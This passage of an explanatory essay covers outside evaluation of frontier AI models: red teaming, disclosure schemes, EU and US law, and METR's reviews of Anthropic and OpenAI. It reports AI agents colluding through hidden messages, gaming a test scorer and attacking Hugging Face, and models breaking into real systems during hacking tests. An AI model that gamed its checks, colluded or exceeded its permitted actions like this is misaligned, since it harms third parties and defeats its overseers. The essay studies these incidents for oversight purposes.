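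Restrictions on dangerous biological knowledge may need to last much longer than those in cybersecurity, because nobody can send out an update that protects people from a new virus within days. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* says that access to biological capabilities may follow the pattern set in cybersecurity. But the list of partners given access would have to be very different. Many of the people who develop vaccines and track outbreaks work at universities, and a list dominated by technology companies would leave them out.

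### The case against how officials and companies do it

Few of the critics want every model open to everyone. RUSI accepts that companies may have good reasons to release models in stages and to vet experts before giving them more access. It objects that nobody has published who sets the tiers, by what criteria, and what people can do if they are denied access. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It said the June directive did not meet that standard.

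In the EU, published law sets out officials' access to models. RUSI contrasts the American order with Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, which let the EU's AI Office request information and evaluate general-purpose models. A company can challenge an official who goes beyond those articles. But these powers are for officials and the experts they appoint, so they don't help a university that only wants to use a model or study it for its own purposes.

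The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, also points out that the NSA's director has a large part in setting the threshold for a covered model and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The threshold may have to stay secret, since a developer who knew the test could train a model to score just under the cutoff. The case for keeping the criteria for trusted partners secret seems much weaker, because knowing that hospitals qualify doesn't help an applicant that isn't one.

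Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that giving the government a role in choosing partners could let officials use access as a weapon. Anthropic had reason to worry about that, because in March the Defense Department had declared it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use of its models. There is no proof that the June directive was connected to the dispute, and the administration restricted OpenAI's model too. But if there was a connection, Anthropic couldn't easily have shown it without published reasons.

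Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was more worried about the companies and said Fable 5's hidden limit strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. A company that keeps its best model for its own research can improve that model faster than academics can, and it decides which results to publish. Anthropic can reply that it gave the public a strong model and restricted only a few uses. Outsiders would find that easier to accept if someone other than the company that benefits had to approve any limit on rivals' research.

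David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Kimi K3 "concerning" and objected to restriction because he feared that the US would lose the AI race if it slowed itself down while other countries ignored its rules. Restrictions could also drive away foreign users. RUSI expects countries that fear losing access to rely more on open-weight models, including Chinese ones, or to build their own. A university abroad might reasonably choose an open-weight model for work that has to last several years, even if that model is weaker.

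Liu proposes two changes that would keep the June order's basic design. The US standards agency, NIST, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Federally funded research centres would assess the government's standards for evaluating models, but officials would still make the final decision. Two of the centres she suggests, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, belong to universities. Both centres already do security work for the Defense Department and have secure buildings, so the plan could start quickly. Ordinary university departments would gain mainly from the published criteria. A group that helps repair widely used software could show that it qualifies, but one that wants to examine the model itself would need a separate category.

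## Who outside the company takes part in assessing a model's risks?

Most outsiders who assess frontier models work for a few specialist organisations and government institutes, and the developer usually decides what they see. Risk assessment means identifying what harm a model could do, estimating how likely and severe it is, and judging whether the safeguards are enough. Among the specialists Hurel and colleagues name, Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer didn't intend, and Irregular tests hacking ability. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures how much substantial work a model can do by itself. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart also tests models before release, though the US government refocused it on national security in 2025.

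### How a developer assesses risk

Companies organise the work differently, but it usually has six steps.

| Step | What an outsider could add | What the outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| List possible harms | Harms the company hasn't thought of | The draft list and the company's plans for the model |
| Test what the model can do | Different tests, and a check on the company's own | A version without safety training or filters, and enough time |
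| Test the safeguards | New ways of getting round them | Details of the filters, and permission to attack them |
| Estimate the remaining risk | A challenge to the company's assumptions | The full argument, with the internal test results |
| Decide whether to release | A view on how much risk is acceptable | The estimate, before the company decides |
| Monitor the model in use | Reports from users and victims | Incident records, and somewhere to send reports |

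Suppose a company worries that criminals will use its new model to break into hospital computers. Its filter blocks 99 out of 100 such requests, so the company rates the remaining risk as low. Someone who has investigated criminal gangs might point out that they don't give up after one refusal. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, a criminal who tries 50 times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. This changes the risk estimate greatly, even with the same test results. The estimate also depends on severity, which a hospital manager could help assess by explaining how long the wards can run without their computers.

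Outsiders also catch ordinary mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model, in which it had counted one person's blank answer as a negative one. METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude. It agreed with the conclusion only because more evidence had appeared since the model's release, including results from its own tests.

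Preparing to show records to an outsider can help a company find incidents it missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three cases where Claude had broken into real systems, and disclosed them in July. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization, staff found a fourth break-in in a set the search had missed. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. It might have missed the fourth incident if it hadn't promised METR the transcripts.

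### Opening the tests to a crowd

Supporters of outside assessment want a wide range of people to do red teaming, because a company's own testers may overlook the same problems it does. The best-known attempt took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. With White House support, the organisers let 2,244 people try to make eight models misbehave, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each person had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or make a false political claim.

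According to the non-profit Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers, participants held 17,469 conversations, and the graders accepted a failure in about 15.5% of them. Everyone was trying to make the models fail, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. But it shows that people with less than an hour and no access to a model's internals can find many problems.

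The DEF CON event gave the companies many free attacks to learn from, but it had limits as a form of public participation. Although the organisers brought in community college students, people at a hacker convention don't represent the wider public. The organisers chose the challenges with the companies' involvement, so participants couldn't easily raise harms that weren't already listed. The organisers also hid which company had made each model and didn't publish their full report until 2024, when several of the models were out of date, so the public couldn't use the results to choose a safer chatbot.

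Later events dealt with some of these problems. At DEF CON in 2024, 495 people tested OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open model. They reported flaws to a panel from the model's safety programme, which paid for reports showing that the model's documentation needed correcting. Participants could see whether their work had changed anything. In late 2024, Singapore's government ran an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries tested four models for stereotypes, both in English and in their own languages. This is a good use of people who aren't AI specialists, because they can recognise insults that a security engineer in San Francisco would miss, such as those based on Indonesian regional stereotypes.

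These events last a few days, but people find faults in models all year. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed a permanent system for reporting them, modelled on software security. It has three parts:

- a standard report that gives the model's version, the steps that cause the flaw and who could suffer from it
- a disclosure programme at every company, covering harms such as bias as well as security, with legal protection for good-faith researchers
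- a coordinating body that passes each report to every company the flaw might affect

The third part matters because the same trick often works on several companies' models. If a researcher tells only one company, the other companies' customers remain exposed, but posting the trick online would also reveal it to criminals. Software security has had bodies to coordinate such disclosures since 1988.

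AI flaws are harder to handle than most software bugs. A programmer can often reproduce a bug every time and fix the line of code that causes it. A model might give dangerous medical advice in three conversations out of a hundred, so a convincing report would need many trials. No single line of code causes this, and further training to stop the bad advice may make the model refuse to answer good questions. Companies would also have to sort useful reports from many complaints about answers people disliked. They already sort reports of security flaws this way, and a standard form would make the extra work more manageable.

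### What the law requires

European and American law gives officials some power to examine frontier models, but gives other outsiders very little.

| Rule | What it says about outsiders | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do so | The Commission could enforce it from 2 August 2026 |
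| EU Code of Practice | Signatories use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Voluntary, since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Some organisations that use high-risk AI must assess its effects on people's rights | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers make similar disclosures | 1 January 2027 |

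Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can require a developer to hand over its documents. If those aren't enough, or if the Office suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. The Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an evaluation by issuing a warning. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike METR, the experts the AI Office appoints don't depend on the company's goodwill for access.

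The Code makes outside evaluation routine for companies that sign it, with two exceptions. A company can skip it if its model is about as safe as one that has already had an outside evaluation, or if it searched early and still couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but a company might also fail to find one because it offers too little time and access. The Code promises evaluators "appropriate" access, but the term remains undefined, which is why Charnock and colleagues proposed their three levels.

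Signatories to the Code also promise some independent evaluators free access to the model after release, and agree not to take legal or technical action against them for testing it or publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. These commitments resemble the two safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024. But the company still decides who qualifies, and Meta has refused to sign the Code.

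Article 27 of the EU AI Act comes closest to the proposal that organisations consult affected groups when assessing a system's impact. Before using a high-risk system, a public body must describe which groups the system could affect, how it might harm them and how people can complain. Banks that use AI to judge whether someone can repay a loan must do the same. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to require these organisations to involve representatives of the affected groups where possible, but the final Act only suggests this in its introductory text. Most private employers that use AI to screen job applicants won't need to make the assessment. The organisation using the system is responsible for the assessment, and it may know little about how the developer trained the model.

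California's SB 53 gives applicants for those jobs no more help. It deals with "catastrophic" risks, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that unfairly denied thousands of women an interview wouldn't normally count. For the risks it covers, the law requires disclosure but not outside testing, so a company can comply by reporting that nobody outside took part. Developers must also tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York.

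Federal politicians may override both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order can't repeal them. Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill would override them for three years. Anthropic also drafted a bill, which leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have replaced so much state law. A national rule could be an improvement if it required independent audits, which neither state does.

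### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes more of its own risk assessment than the law requires. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers three ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe: acting against people's intentions in high-stakes settings (misalignment), automating research, and helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's argument about misalignment rests on eight claims. The company thinks that its models probably can't do much serious harm without anyone noticing, that they are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, and that its monitoring would probably limit the damage if they did. The report includes a review of this argument by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review is hardly independent.

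METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October. The reviewers call it "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained material missing from the public version, and did no new testing of the models for the review. Anthropic could have blocked publication or cut any part of the review, but it made no cuts. The reviewers made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments and kept their conclusions.

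Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they put much less weight on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

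An invented example shows why the last point is so damaging. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. The company's method finds low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 70% of the time when it is high. If the company reports that the risk is low, your estimate should fall only to about 16%, so you have learned little from the report.

METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic also limits how long that agreement can last. Good values may keep a model safe when people give it harder work, but safety that comes from limited capability is no reassurance about the model's successor, and Anthropic releases new models every few months. METR's reason is therefore the most important part of its review.

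METR's reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report couldn't have reached this judgement. The public knows from the review that the examples exist and what METR concluded from them, but can't check whether METR interpreted them correctly. Anthropic may have a good reason to withhold them, since a detailed account of what the monitoring misses would help anyone trying to evade it.

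### More access, more redaction

Anthropic has gradually shown METR more of its evidence. In October 2025, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company computers and a place to work. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

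The first big results came on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose these removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

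Jurkovic and colleagues published their October review without redactions, but they had seen far less than METR. An evaluator with better access sees more confidential information, so the public has to take more of its conclusions on trust. Anthropic could reduce this problem by agreeing to release the redacted evidence after a year or two, when it would be of little use to competitors. A second evaluator could also examine the same evidence in confidence and say whether it agreed with METR's conclusions.

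On the same day, METR reviewed Anthropic's public account of the subject in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public and private versions of the risk report differed noticeably on this point. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

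Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97 was below the threshold of two, and the company thought it was more likely too high than too low. But a reader who saw "not yet" would probably have assumed the estimate was well below the threshold. Only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed this out.

### Investigating the break-in at Hugging Face

Access after an incident can answer questions that pre-release testing can't. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. Hundreds of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share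 AI models and data.

OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research work at its offices for a total of six days. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they received about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and raw reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

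The transcripts also revealed a motive that Hugging Face could hardly have worked out from its own records. The agents attacked the company mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

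The investigators' understanding improved each time OpenAI gave them more access. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted the gaps in their draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied nearly all the relevant records. METR checked how complete the records were by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. On the third visit, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the cheating. Had they made only a single two-day visit, the published report would have contained that mistake.

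The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to say clearly that an action was malicious. METR didn't catch it lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. Using another company's model would have reduced this risk, though OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor.

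OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions before the work began. They left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards were effective, whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Six days were enough to explain what the agents did, but preventing a repeat depends on answering the omitted questions. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and judge the proposed remedies, which could take weeks or months.

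No American body has powers over AI incidents comparable to those the National Transportation Safety Board has over airliner crashes in the US. The board doesn't need the airline's permission to investigate, and the airline can't delete parts of the report. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting investigators while its own inquiry was still under way, but a company with more to hide could choose not to invite anyone.

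### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

METR doesn't take payment from the companies for these assessments, but it accepts free use of their models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of credits at OpenAI. METR can't pay salaries with the credits, so they create less of a conflict than a fee would. The companies have more influence through their power over access and publication.

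METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Such terms have varied a good deal between projects.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR received | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, August | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts and interviews | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
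| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of API access | Anthropic could edit the text, with METR's approval |
| Review of the misalignment argument, October | The internal risk report | Anthropic could cut any part or veto publication |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November | Extensive internal data | Anthropic could remove non-public information |

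Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. By comparison, an accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would generally have to withdraw.

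Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A bank can't turn its supervisor away, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it liked, with some damage to its reputation. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to be critical is less convincing, because METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic's evidence, including in a review that Anthropic could have vetoed. Close ties could still affect a report in ways that readers never see. METR admits that while investigating OpenAI it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of its decisions during drafting and editing, though it says it stands by its substantive conclusions.

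METR has also assessed several companies at once, in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. A joint assessment gives each company less power over the evaluator, because the work can continue if one withdraws, and people would notice its absence.

Public money doesn't solve the problem by itself. Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't need the companies' money, but it still needs their models, and it temporarily lost access to new ones in September. A voluntary standard called AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access for the question under study. Charnock and colleagues point out that such standards would also save time negotiating terms. Financial auditors take fees from the companies they audit,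 but they can still be useful because the law requires the audit, sets rules on independence and punishes auditors who break them. A government could go further for AI by charging every large developer a fee and letting a public body choose the evaluators, who would then lose nothing by annoying a developer.

### Why the public is mostly absent

None of METR's reviews describes a role for ordinary users or people a model might harm. This is partly because of the harms companies choose to assess. Anthropic's report is about catastrophes, and the drafters of the EU's Code moved large-scale discrimination to the optional list. Rejected job applicants can help more with assessing bias than with assessing whether a model could hide its intentions from its developer.

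Companies and evaluators can also argue that the work needs specialists and secrecy. Someone who tests whether a model can help design a virus has to know enough biology to recognise a correct answer, and publishing that answer could be dangerous. Tests can go wrong even when experts run them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines an exercise in which the British institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, which was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

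That is a strong argument for leaving dangerous tests to specialists, but it applies to only some of the six steps. Other people can help decide which harms to look for, and much of that list needn't be secret. The people affected by the British test also knew what the model had done to them, which the testers had missed. A public reporting system would have given them somewhere to report it.

Specialists don't have to be the ones who set the acceptable level of risk, as Mushkani argued about AI in cities. At present the company sets it. According to its August report, Anthropic had changed its thresholds for both automated research and chemical and biological weapons since its previous risk report. It may have had good technical reasons, but the thresholds also determine how much danger other people have to accept.

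Nuclear power offers a precedent. In 1987 the public inquiry into a new British power station, Sizewell B, recommended that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable so that people could debate them. The regulator did so the following year, proposing that no large industrial plant should expose a member of the public to more than a one in 10,000 chance of death per year. Engineers still did the calculations, but anyone could read the limit and argue that it was too high.

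AI evaluators can't yet measure risk nearly as well as nuclear engineers can, so a numerical limit on risk might create false confidence. A citizens' panel could instead decide what evidence a company must produce before releasing a model that might help someone attack a hospital. The panel could hear from hospital staff, security experts and the developer without seeing secret test results. An evaluator such as METR could then check privately whether the company had met the standard and publish its conclusion.
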